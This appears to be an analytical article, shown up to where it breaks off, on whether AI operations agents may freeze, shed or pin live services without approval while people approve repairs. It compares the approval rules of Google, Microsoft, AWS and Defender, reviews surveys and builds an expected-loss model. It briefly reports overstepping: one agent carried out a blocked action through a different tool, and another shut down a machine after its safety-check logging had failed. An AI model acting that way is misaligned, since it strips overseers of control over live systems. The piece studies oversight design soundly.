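# Letting AI operations agents freeze, shed or pin without approval while people sign off on repairs

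## Holding moves, repairs and the rule that separates them

An AI operations agent is a language-model system that monitors a live computer service, investigates faults and can propose or make changes. Companies that run large online services have long kept engineers on call to diagnose faults and restore service, and agents now do part of that job. It is hard to decide how much agents may change without approval, because one wrong command on a live system can cut off every user at once.

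One proposed answer is a split rule that lets the agent make holding moves on its own. A holding move is meant to stop harm from growing without correcting its cause, such as halting a software release or steering customers away from broken machines. Before any repair, meaning a change that should remove the cause, the agent must stop at an approval gate and wait for a named person to accept or refuse. The rule assumes that holding is the safe part of the work, which is plausible but needs checking.

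### From alert to recovery

Google runs an agent of this kind called AI Operator, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's term for keeping services up). When an alert comes in, AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, reading logs and checking the state of related programs, and tests hypotheses about the cause. It then picks a mitigation, an action that reduces the fault's impact. Before anything changes, a separate control program checks the request by doing a dry run, confirming that the action belongs to an open incident and looking for other actions already under way.

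After the change, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the loop ends; otherwise, the agent investigates again and tries something else. When it cannot find the root cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the case and its notes to a human engineer. Under Google's autonomy levels, a person must for now accept the agent's suggestion for critical operations, while the agent acts alone in minor incidents.

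In this loop diagnosis comes first and action second. Google has taught its human engineers the opposite order for years.

### Stopping the damage before finding the cause

The advice goes back at least to *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on site reliability. The chapter advises engineers facing a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause. They might divert traffic from a broken cluster, drop traffic wholesale or switch off subsystems. If a bug is corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system may be better than letting it run. The chapter draws on pilot training, which teaches pilots to fly the aeroplane before troubleshooting it.

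The name "generic mitigations" came later, in Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of the 2018 follow-up volume. It covers actions that first responders take before anyone fully understands the cause. Google concedes that these are "blunt instruments" and may disrupt the service in other ways. It argues for them using the example of an outage in Europe that prevented customers from creating new clusters (groups of machines) on its cloud. By 09:56 Pacific time, about three hours after the first alarm, the responders suspected a corrupt software image and began building a precise remedy. The errors did not stop until 12:11. Google estimates that rolling all the images back to a known good state would have ended the trouble by 10:00.

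Mace (2019), a Google engineer, gave a talk on the idea before publishing the article most people know. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) lists seven patterns: rolling back software, rolling back data, running in a degraded mode, adding capacity, blocking a troublesome user or query, draining traffic to another place, and quarantining whatever is causing harm. An action qualifies if "you don't need to fully understand your outage to use it". Engineers still need to do some diagnosis, though. In Mace's example, an engineer drains one instance because a new release triggered errors, then meets the same errors half an hour later when the next instance gets the release.

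### A failing checkout at 03:10

In an invented example, an online shop runs its checkout service in three zones. Each zone is a separate group of machines that has its own database and serves a third of the customers. A new version goes live in zone A at 03:00 and is scheduled for zone B at 03:25 and zone C at 03:40. At 03:10, half of the checkouts in zone A start failing, and the logs show many requests that could not get a database connection. Either of two faults would produce these errors. The agent is 70% sure that the new version is to blame, because it opens more connections than its settings allow. It sees a 30% chance that zone A's database has slowed down for an unrelated reason, which would keep every connection busy for longer.

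The agent has three kinds of holding move. A freeze stops further change. In this case it pauses the release, so zones B and C keep the old version. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a command for this. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout pause*, a paused deployment keeps running in its current state, and new updates have no effect. Zone A would go on failing, because a freeze only keeps the fault from spreading. A shed drops or diverts some work, traffic or machines to protect the rest, for instance by sending zone A's customers to B and C. A pin locks a version, setting or route so that it cannot change. The agent might pin B and C to the old version in case another automatic process starts a fresh machine at 03:20 and installs the newest software on it. The repair would be a new configuration with a higher connection limit, or a correction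 to the code.

Suppose the agent makes the repair immediately, raising the limit at 03:13. If the new version is at fault, the failures stop within minutes and nobody has to wake up, which is the best possible outcome. If the database is at fault, the higher limit adds load when it is already struggling. Nearly every checkout in zone A then fails, and the engineer who is eventually called has to untangle two changes instead of one.

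Suppose instead that the agent changes nothing and calls the engineer, who reaches a laptop at 03:25 and approves the new limit at 03:45. Zone A loses half its checkouts until then. The release also continues, so if the new version is faulty, zone B starts failing at 03:25 and zone C at 03:40, and the share of customers affected rises from one in six to one in two.

If the agent instead holds and then asks, it pauses the release at 03:12, pins B and C, and diverts zone A's customers. By 03:15 checkouts succeed again under either explanation, since B and C have the old version and healthy databases. When the engineer opens the laptop at 03:25, zone A is idle but intact. If its database is still slow with no customers on it, the new version is probably not the cause, and the engineer can refuse the higher limit and look for another cause, such as a runaway backup job.

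This course is safer in the invented example because zones B and C have room for extra customers at three in the morning, which they might not have at midday. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly describe draining a cell, one of Google's groups of machines, as low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. It is also safer because the fault stayed in its zone. In Google's account of a 2017 outage of its Home speaker, engineers drained one failing cluster and pushed the errors into other cells, because the excess requests moved with the traffic.

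### Moves that fit on both sides

Engineers reading the checkout story may ask why nobody rolled zone A back to the old version. Rollback, which returns software or settings to an earlier version, is the hardest move to classify. It resembles a holding move because it comes first on Mace's list and needs little diagnosis. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a rollback strategy that protects customers even before anyone knows whether the new deployment caused the problem. But if the release did cause the problem, rolling it back removes the cause from the live system, as a repair does. The choice of tool doesn't settle the classification either, because *kubectl rollout* in Kubernetes has single-line commands for pausing, restarting and undoing a release.

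Much depends on whether rollback counts as a holding move or a repair. *How to fight production incidents* (2023), a set of slides on a Microsoft study of outages in its Teams service, gives rollback as the most common remedy, at 22.4% of incidents, followed by infrastructure changes at 21.1%. Configuration fixes account for 13.2% and code fixes for 7.9%, so engineers stopped the damage in nearly 80% of incidents without the two kinds of change that everybody would call a repair. If rollback counts as a holding move, the agent can use the most common remedy without waiting for a person to approve it.

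There are technical reasons for the cautious answer. The simplest example in AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* is a new version that starts compressing the data it writes to disk. The old version cannot read the compressed data, so rolling back causes a new failure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI-written code brings dozens of changes in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between.

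The risk of a restart or failover (switching work to a standby machine) depends on what the machine was holding in memory. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operations agents, rates failover as generally low-risk for front-end machines that store nothing. Changing which copy of a database leads the others can put writes out of order or lose some of them.

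Even a pin can be a configuration change. In the European cluster outage, one option was to make clusters fetch the image from a fixed internal source, which needed a new configuration and about an hour of rebuilding. A configuration change can also have the effect of a shed. Many programs have feature flags, configuration settings that switch a feature on or off, and AWS notes that if a release misbehaves, operators can turn the feature off without rolling anything back.

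A workable rule for separating holding moves from repairs therefore needs more than a list of verbs. It has to name rollback, restart and failover explicitly, and probably separately for each service.

### Reversible, low-impact and not corrective

Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. An action is reversible if someone can undo it, low-impact if little breaks while it is in force, and non-corrective if it leaves the cause of the problem alone. Holding moves are non-corrective by definition, but they are not necessarily reversible or low-impact.

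| Action | Reversible? | Low-impact? | Leaves the cause alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a release | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Draining a zone at peak load | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dropping orders from a full queue | No | Depends on the orders | Yes |
| Raising a connection limit | Yes | Only if the diagnosis is right | No |
| Rolling back after a change of data format | Often not | No | Not if the release was the cause |

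Published designs differ on which actions an agent may take without approval. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, allows only reversible ones, such as isolating an email. The agent must also rehearse each containment measure on a copy of the network, evidently because its designers did not think reversibility was enough. One danger they had in mind was quarantining the only working DNS server, the machine that turns names into network addresses. An operator can undo that in seconds, but much of the network is unusable until then. Bilal and colleagues classify actions with well-tested rollback paths as low-risk, which conflates reversibility with low impact.

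Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, assess the properties separately and measure the effect of merging them. Their agent scores each action on blast radius (how much of a system, and how many users, the action can harm if it is wrong), the chance of a successful rollback, and the agent's own uncertainty. The agent rejects any action that fails even one limit. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart scores 0.70 for blast radius and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

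In tests on a 41-service ticket-booking system with deliberately injected faults, the agent's actions failed or made matters worse in 11.2% of cases. When the three scores were combined into one, that rose to 15.2%, about 36% more. In one case, similar to the checkout story, a payment service lost part of its network and the diagnosis had a confidence of 0.72. The standard runbook called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The agent rejected the restart as too hard to undo and drained connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. The percentages will not carry over to a real company, because this was a test bench with twelve predefined actions, but the reason for keeping the scores separate should still apply.

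None of the three scores measures whether an action is corrective. An agent that relied on them could make a repair without approval if the repair were small, easy to undo and well understood, and it would refuse a holding move that was none of these. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one predictor for blast radius and a separate test of confidence in the rollback. The split rule instead sorts actions by purpose, which it uses as a stand-in for risk.

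### The case for the rule, and three doubts

Even a crude holding move may be worth having, because people are slow, especially at night. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), a Microsoft study of Teams, attributes 30% of the delay in mitigation to manual steps. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) examined 156 severe incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Monitors caught 74% of them automatically, but people carried out most of the mitigations by hand, and in May a quarter of incidents took about 49 hours or more to mitigate. Faster holding would not have helped with all of these. Rerouting traffic was the effective action in only 4.5% of incidents and a restart in 9%, while 28% needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration.

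Holding also gives people time to think and limits the damage a wrong diagnosis can do, as the checkout story shows. But people can waste that time. Before the Google Home outage, a developer noticed odd traffic and stopped the release at 25% of users. The team then blamed the wrong bug, raised a quota and restarted the release. It reached every device twelve days after the halt, and users lost half their requests that weekend.

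The first of three remaining doubts is that holding moves may carry hidden risk. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes how a risky attempt to shed load during a 2016 YouTube outage set off a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down the next. If such failures are common, the rule lets agents take some of the most dangerous actions without approval.

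Overuse is another worry. Mace wanted panic buttons that any engineer would press "at the slightest suspicion they might help". That is sensible encouragement for a hesitant human at 2 AM, but an agent with free use of the same buttons may press them far too often. In 48% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, the right response was no technical action, though a person had to check to find that out. An agent that held on every such alert would produce many false holds, meaning holding moves that were unnecessary or did not fit the fault, and each one would delay a release or reduce capacity.

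The last doubt is whether the human sign-off is a meaningful check. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and the engineer at 03:25 is likely to show it, being half awake with a tidy diagnosis on the screen and a button to approve it. By then the agent has also decided which zones serve customers and which machines stand idle, so the engineer is choosing a repair for a system the agent has already rearranged.

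## How companies divide actions between agents and people

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have published rules about which changes an agent may make without asking. Most of these rules divide changes by risk, type of command or the agent's past record, rather than separating holding from repairing. The closest match to the split rule is one that security teams use against intruders. The documents describe what each company intends its agents to do, and only a few report results.

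### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Google sorts its automation into five levels, according to how much of an incident it can handle without a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define them roughly like this:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Investigate, approve and carry out every change |
| L1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Approve the change and make it themselves |
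| L2 | Also carries out the change | Approve each plan first |
| L3 | Decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined cases | Handle anything new |
| L4 | Plans a whole series of actions and adapts it until the service recovers | Have no required step |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up from L2, an agent has to build a track record. After Google's engineers deal with an incident, software lists the mitigations they seem to have applied, and the engineers accept or correct the list. Google grades the agent against these confirmed answers. An agent that proposes only "rollback" fails, because it has to name the exact program and version. An agent that does well for long enough on one kind of incident may act alone on that kind only.

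Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents but gives no success rate. Its reported time savings come from L1 tools, which only help a human engineer. AI-written hypotheses about the cause cut the average time to mitigate by 10%, and automatically assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% in the incidents they support.

This scheme does not reserve repairs for people. Google wants agents to take over routine incidents such as local capacity shortages. It also expects AI to make repairs during incidents by writing and deploying small patches.

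In Microsoft's own Azure network, agents already make repairs alone. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar ladder, from level 0, where the agent only advises, to level 4, where it can also refine its own procedures. One agent plans a fix for a faulty router or switch, another carries it out, and a third checks the result and rolls the change back if the check fails. Agents move up the ladder based on measures such as their success rate and how often people override them. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, the agent automatically drops to a lower level for that category.

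Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. They acted unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, and none of those mistakes had an effect that customers could see. These figures are good, but they come from the engineer who presents the system, who doesn't say how many incidents there were. The figures also combine holding moves with repairs, so the 5% is not a rate of false holds. Even so, this is the clearest published counterexample to the idea that repairs have to wait for a person.

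### A gateway that can withdraw permission

A good record doesn't guarantee that an action is safe today, so Google doesn't let its agents directly run commands that change live systems. Agents send their requests to the control program that does the dry run. This program offers a limited set of tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, turns each request into a concrete plan and calculates a risk score. The risk assessment takes into account deployments under way, other active incidents, the time of day and how much more downtime the service is allowed.

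When an agent asks to act alone, the gateway downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval if the score is too high or the live system looks abnormal. An agent may therefore need approval for an action it could take alone earlier the same day.

A cell drain becomes much riskier at a regional peak. Before any drain, the control program checks that the remaining cells have enough capacity, and it enforces a global limit on how fast drains can happen. It applies both safeguards to human callers too, because Google wants its tools to be unable to take down the whole system at once, whoever is using them.

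This directly challenges the split rule, which would let the agent drain traffic at any hour because draining is a typical holding move. In the checkout example, Google's gateway would probably let an agent divert zone A's customers at three in the morning, if it counted the incident as minor, but stop it at midday. In the Azure network, too, agents have to work out which customers an action could affect, whether enough spare equipment exists and what other work is in progress. If the blast radius is too large, the system blocks the action, whatever its purpose, and calls a person.

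Google also gives its engineers a "Red Button" for large, complicated outages. They can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or revoke L3 permission everywhere at once. This could be valuable when several agents are freezing, shedding or pinning on the same system.

### Rules by type of command

The agents that cloud companies sell to customers follow simpler rules. Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's product for running services on its cloud. On live systems, it can currently read freely, must wait for approval before changing anything, and cannot delete, according to a Microsoft engineering post about the agent's first year.

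According to Microsoft's product documentation, the agent can list machines or look up settings without waiting for approval. Restarting an app or resizing a machine counts as a write, which needs approval in Review mode. The agent never runs delete or remove commands, so people have to delete things by hand. It also refuses every command for Key Vault, the service where customers store passwords and encryption keys.

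AWS started from a more cautious position. Its DevOps Agent could only read until an update dated 25 August 2026 let it make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature within days. Every change needs an operator's approval each time, and three separate limits determine what the agent can do once it has that approval:

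- The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it could ever do. The ready-made version is broad and excludes little beyond the services that manage identities and credentials. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes its purpose as "operator-approved mutations".
- When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that resource.
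- AWS keeps a list of supported actions, and the temporary credentials can never include anything else.

Takayama ran into the third limit in the first test, after deleting a firewall rule so that an application lost contact with its database. The agent investigated and drew up a plan that included restoring access, but the system blocked that step because it wasn't on AWS's list. In a second test, the fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for permission to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

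The agent refuses some requests even when a person has approved them. It does not delete resources, because AWS wants operators to do that with their own credentials. It also does not change the boundaries on its own permissions or pass a role to another program, which could indirectly widen its access.

Both products treat holding moves and repairs alike. In the checkout example, either agent could have finished reading the logs by 03:12. Azure's agent in Review mode, or the AWS agent at any time, would have waited until the engineer reached a laptop at 03:25 before diverting any customers. This gives people more control but delays containment, and fast containment is what makes the split rule attractive.

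Sorting by command also has some odd results. A ban on "remove" might stop an agent from taking an unhealthy machine out of a load balancer's pool, which is an ordinary shed. Microsoft classifies the command that grants someone new access rights as a normal write, the same as a restart. Agents can also get around command rules. Until a recent fix, Microsoft's agent could carry out a blocked action by using a different tool.

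### Azure's conflicting defaults

Whether Azure's agent waits for approval depends on a setting. In Review mode, it proposes an action that only the agent's administrators can accept or refuse. In Autonomous mode, it acts without approval and reports afterwards.

Microsoft calls Review the default, and new agents start in that mode. But in the same guide to run modes, it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, and the agent-wide setting applies only when a plan has no mode of its own. As of June 2026, a team that wrote an incident response plan and left its mode unchanged would seem to get Autonomous, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents (those on systems that customers use).

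Another default reduces the danger by giving a new agent read-only access, so it can't change anything until an administrator gives it more. If an agent in Autonomous mode lacks permission for a change, it asks a user for temporary access, which works much like an approval gate. Once an administrator grants the agent write access, it no longer has to ask. The administrator may only want to let engineers approve restarts from their phones, and may not realise that the agent will stop asking them for approval when it follows the incident plan.

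The approval buttons also cover only operations on Azure itself. The agent can send emails and Teams messages and query outside systems without approval unless the customer adds further checks. The same presumably applies to a holding move made through another company's software, such as switching off a feature flag.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. This resembles Google's ladder, but the test is weaker. Google compares the agent with what engineers actually did, whereas consistent approvals may partly reflect that busy people tend to approve what they are shown.

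### Sorting by impact and reversibility

Microsoft treats its rule for writes as provisional. It argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, the human is still running the system one click at a time. It also doubts that any policy can classify restarts, drains and shutdowns from the command alone.

Microsoft's engineers are building a guard, separate from the agent, that scores each proposed action on three inputs. The first is the operation, since shutting a machine down is more serious than restarting it. The second is the target, which might be a disposable test machine or something that every other service needs. The third is the evidence, meaning whether the agent has current proof that the host is unresponsive or has skipped a check. Microsoft added this third input after its agent shut down a virtual machine even though the logging service its safety checks relied on had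 failed. Low-risk actions with fresh evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

The split rule divides actions by their purpose and doesn't check whether the agent has read the situation correctly. The evidence test is a useful addition because an independent check of the evidence is one of the few ways to catch a false hold before it happens.

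AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly advises customers to divide actions into three tiers. The agent acts alone when the risk is low and the action is reversible, acts and notifies an operator in the second tier, and must ask before taking high-risk or irreversible actions. AWS warns that uniform oversight can delay routine work or let a serious decision through unchecked. Its own DevOps Agent needs approval for every change, which is close to uniform oversight, though that may just be caution about a new feature.

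The same AWS guidance recommends a time limit for reviewers to answer, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For a live service, the obvious safe default is a holding move. An agent could ask for permission to drain the zone, wait three minutes and then drain it if nobody has objected. This version of the split rule would let people decide without leaving the service unprotected when nobody answers.

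Switching off a feature flag looks like the best candidate for a holding action that agents can take without approval. It takes effect in milliseconds and needs no new deployment, and operators can reverse it just as quickly. LaunchDarkly, which sells flag software and so has reason to praise flags, has connected its product to AWS's DevOps Agent. During an incident, the agent finds the relevant flag and recommends switching it off as the first step in containment, before anyone considers a full rollback. Even in LaunchDarkly's own account, though, the operator makes the final decision, and much of the benefit of a fast switch is lost if that person needs ten minutes to wake up and read the message.

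AWS is also trying to reduce the need for human review. On 1 December 2026 it announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that converts a customer's rules for an agent into formal logic and proves that the agent will stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as an answer to agents that constantly wait for people. A company could presumably write its rule for dividing actions between agents and people in this form. The rule could still be a bad one, though. If it permitted draining a zone, for example, an agent could drain one at the midday peak without breaking the rule.

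### Containing attackers first

Microsoft Defender, a security product, has the clearest working example of the split rule. Its automatic attack disruption combines signals from email, user accounts and devices, decides which accounts and devices an attacker controls, and cuts them off. Microsoft leaves it to the customer's security team to investigate, remove the attacker and bring the machines back online.

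The automatic actions fit the definition of holding moves. Isolating a laptop sheds one machine to protect the others, and suspending an account freezes it. Neither removes the attacker's software or fixes the weakness that let the attacker in. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, a person can reverse the containment by clicking on the device or account and releasing it.

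Defender also has one of the few published error rates in this area. Microsoft keeps the precision of its containment detectors, the share of their alarms that turn out to be right, at 99% or higher, based on data from real customers. At 99%, about five of every 500 isolations would hit innocent machines. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) points out that this figure describes the detectors, and that the rate of mistakes at any one company will depend on what its staff normally do. Microsoft has published no false-positive rate for the system as a whole. Precision also leaves out the attacks that the detectors miss.

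Microsoft limits the damage from the remaining mistakes by restricting what Defender can do. Since May 2026, a preview version has let Defender cut a compromised device off from the network directly. Previously, Defender made other devices refuse to communicate with the compromised one. The direct cutoff applies only to workstations and has a time limit, so the device comes back even if nobody remembers to reconnect it. On machines that the whole company needs, such as those that check logins, Defender blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves the essential functions running. Customers can exempt individual devices. trackr.live suggests exempting those that can't tolerate even a brief mistake, such as a tablet in an operating theatre, although Microsoft discourages exemptions because they weaken the protection.

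In a case Microsoft uses to advertise the feature, an employee of QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised an alarm at 09:23:20. Defender decided to isolate the device at 09:25:02 and had finished by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alarm. No analyst had acted by then, and the attacker's next program never arrived. QNET's team received a contained device and could take its time investigating the cause. This is a single success story chosen by the vendor, but it shows the sequence the split rule is meant to produce.

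Defender is a better precedent for the rule than for the agents in question. It uses specialised models, including decision trees and small language models, to recognise attacks and choose from a short list of responses. A general agent that reads logs and chooses among hundreds of commands can go wrong in many more ways.

*SENTINEL-RL*, the research design that allows only reversible containment without approval, comes closer to such an agent. A second AI, the critic, must first check that the evidence supports the action, and the system must write a script to undo whatever it proposes. An analyst must approve irreversible actions. The designers count disconnecting a host as irreversible, apparently because of how much disruption it causes, although a host can be reconnected and Defender isolates workstations automatically.

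The design is inconsistent about when a person must approve an action. One passage allows reversible containment without approval, while another requires a human click before any change to infrastructure. Its detection also falls well short of Defender's stated standard. On eight days of recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *SENTINEL-RL* reached a precision of 0.91 and found 87% of the simulated attacks. If it acted on every alarm at that precision, about one containment in eleven would be a false hold.

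The split rule appears in security first partly because containment and repair are separate jobs there. An intruder can spread to other machines while the team waits for approval, and removing one thoroughly takes hours or days. Mistakes also usually do little harm, since a wrongly isolated laptop mostly inconveniences one employee. Wrongly draining a zone in an online service can affect every customer, so Defender's record isn't enough to show that the rule would be safe in operations.

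### The checkout example under each rule

The published rules would treat diverting zone A's customers, a holding move, and raising the connection limit, a repair, as follows:

| System | Holding move | Repair | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Acts alone in minor incidents if risk is low | Same | Severity and current risk |
| Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | Waits | Waits | Whether anything changes |
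| Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode | Acts alone | Acts alone | Permissions |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Waits | Waits | Whether anything changes |
| Malik's network agents | Act alone in approved categories | Same | Track record and blast radius |
| *SENTINEL-RL* | Acts alone if reversible | Waits if irreversible | Reversibility |
| Defender's attack disruption | Acts alone | People do it | Purpose |

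Only Defender divides actions by whether their purpose is containment or repair. The research design divides them by reversibility, which often leads to the same division because containment tends to be reversible, but it would also let an agent make a reversible repair without approval.

### What organisations report in surveys

Company documents can't show what customers actually allow, and surveys help only a little. They generally ask whether agents may take any action without approval, and don't distinguish between pausing a release and rewriting a configuration. Companies that sell monitoring software paid for several of these surveys.

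Agents are common in operations. In *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026*, by the monitoring company Dynatrace, 72% of respondents use them for IT operations and software delivery. Dynatrace also surveyed 919 IT leaders about reliability engineering. *SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports that half of the reliability engineers among them use AI tools for automated incident response. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, but 56% can't measure the quality of the output.

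Figures on how many companies let agents act without approval seem to conflict. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and that only 49% can audit everything the agents do. In the same month, the monitoring company Riverbed announced that 77% of companies require human approval (The Agile Brand Guide, *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026). Both could be true if companies let agents sort support tickets alone but require approval for restarting servers.

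Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, describes Riverbed's 77% as companies that hesitate to let AI act without approval. This is a much weaker claim than saying they require approval, because a company can hesitate and still let AI act without it.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents a more specific question about changes to live systems. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said they already let agents make certain production changes based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. Companies rarely rewrite their policies that fast, so some of the drop probably reflects a different set of respondents. The question also combines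 organisations that allow it now with those that only plan to.

Larger, less specialised surveys also had mixed results. Over half of 3,600 decision-makers said that their AI can act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries and found that agent use had risen sharply over the year but that most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

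In a Dynatrace survey, 45% of respondents had difficulty defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. People currently verify 69% of agents' decisions, according to the same survey. The split rule is appealing partly because an organisation without a risk score or a long record of graded incidents could adopt it quickly.

### How common the split rule is

Written policies that let agents running live services freeze, shed or pin without approval, but require people to approve repairs, appear to be rare. The products that Microsoft and AWS sell either prevent the agent from making any change on its own or, in Azure's Autonomous mode, let it make almost any change. Google and Microsoft use risk and track record to decide what the agents on their own systems may do without approval, which can include repairs. Defender does follow this rule, but for a different job and with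 a much shorter list of actions.

The rule may be more common in practice than on paper, because customers can set it up themselves. Microsoft lets an administrator give the Azure agent a custom role that covers only specific actions. Suppose that role allows restarts and traffic changes but no changes to code or configuration, and the incident plan is in Autonomous mode. The agent would then hold without asking, but would have to request access from a person to make a repair. This works only if Azure's permissions cleanly separate holds from repairs, and they may not for actions such as rollback.

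## When holding without approval lowers the expected loss

Letting an agent hold without approval makes sense only if its holds prevent more loss, on average, than they cause. That depends on how often the agent picks a hold that fits the fault, and on how long a mistaken hold stays in place. A simple model with invented numbers helps to compare the split rule with a rule that requires approval for everything, like the one AWS applies to its DevOps Agent.

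### One incident under two rules

An unaddressed fault costs a service u dollars a minute. A hold that fits the fault lowers the loss to h. A false hold leaves the fault untouched and raises the loss to u + x, perhaps because it crowds customers onto fewer machines. The agent's hold fits with probability q. A person takes d minutes to answer and approve, and the repair takes another T minutes. A reviewer always approves a hold that fits and catches a false one with probability c.

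Suppose u is $1,000, h is $300 and x is $500. Approval takes 10 minutes, the repair takes 60, and the reviewer catches half of the false holds.

If everything needs approval, the first ten minutes cost $10,000 whatever the agent proposes. A hold that fits then reduces the loss to $300 a minute for the hour of repair. If the hold doesn't fit, that hour costs $1,000 a minute if the reviewer rejects the hold and $1,500 a minute if the reviewer approves it.

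Under the split rule, the hold starts immediately. In the worst version, the person reviews only the repair, and the hold isn't reconsidered until the repair is finished, 70 minutes later. Over that time, a fitting hold costs $300 a minute and a false one costs $1,500 a minute. In a better version, the person who arrives at minute 10 also reviews the hold.

| Expected loss | 90% of holds fit | 60% of holds fit |
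|---|---|---|
| Approval for everything | $33,700 | $50,800 |
| Split rule, nobody reviews the hold | $29,400 | $54,600 |
| Split rule, a person reviews the hold at minute 10 | $27,900 | $48,600 |

Without a review, the split rule saves $4,300 when nine holds in ten fit and costs $3,800 more when only six in ten do. In general, it comes out ahead when

d[q(u − h) − (1 − q)x] > (1 − q)cxT.

The left side is the average gain from holding during the d minutes before anyone answers. The right side is the loss from false holds that a reviewer would have caught but that stay in place during the repair. With these numbers, the two sides are equal when about 74% of holds fit.

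### Reviewing a hold that is already running

With a review at minute 10, the break-even point falls to x/(x + u − h), or about 42%. After the review, both rules leave the service in the same position, with the same chance that a false hold is in place, so the length of the repair and the skill of the reviewer don't affect the comparison. During the first ten minutes, a fitting hold saves $700 a minute and a false one costs an extra $500 a minute, so holding without approval lowers the expected loss if the hold fits more than 5 times in 12.

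Most of the risk in the split rule therefore comes from forgetting about the hold. A company can remove much of that risk by asking the engineer who approves the repair to also confirm or lift the hold.

This assumes that people judge a running hold as well as they judge a proposed one, which is doubtful. A drained zone may look normal to someone who has just woken up, and lifting the hold may feel riskier than leaving it in place. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of running false holds instead of half, the break-even point rises to 64%.

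A successful hold can also make the incident look less urgent. Even with a review and a 90% chance of a fit, the split rule loses its whole advantage if the engineer responds about 14 minutes later because the graphs have settled.

### When the numbers change

The break-even point varies a lot between situations. Each row below changes only what it names and leaves the other numbers as they were.

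| Situation | Break-even, no review | Break-even, review on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 74% | 42% |
| A person answers in 2 minutes | 92% | 42% |
| A person answers in 30 minutes | 59% | 42% |
| The repair takes 4 hours | 90% | 42% |
| The reviewer catches 90% of false holds | 82% | 42% |
| Peak traffic: a false hold adds $3,000 a minute | 94% | 81% |
| Pausing a release: a fit saves $100 a minute, a mistake adds $20 | 44% | 17% |

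The split rule is more attractive when approval is slow, as it may be at night, than when the office is full of engineers. Long repairs make it less attractive if nobody reviews the hold. If a repair takes about 49 hours, like the slower ones in Ranganathan and colleagues' Microsoft incidents, an unreviewed hold would need to fit the incident about 99% of the time to lower the expected loss.

The last two rows show a problem with sorting actions by purpose. Draining a zone at peak and pausing a release are both holding actions, but even with a review, draining must be the right response 81% of the time to lower the expected loss, while pausing must be right only 17% of the time. The model probably understates the case for pausing because it treats the loss per minute as constant, whereas in the checkout example a faulty release would spread from one zone to three unless someone stopped it.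 A company could reasonably let an agent pause releases on a weak suspicion and still require approval for a midday drain.

### How often a hold would fit

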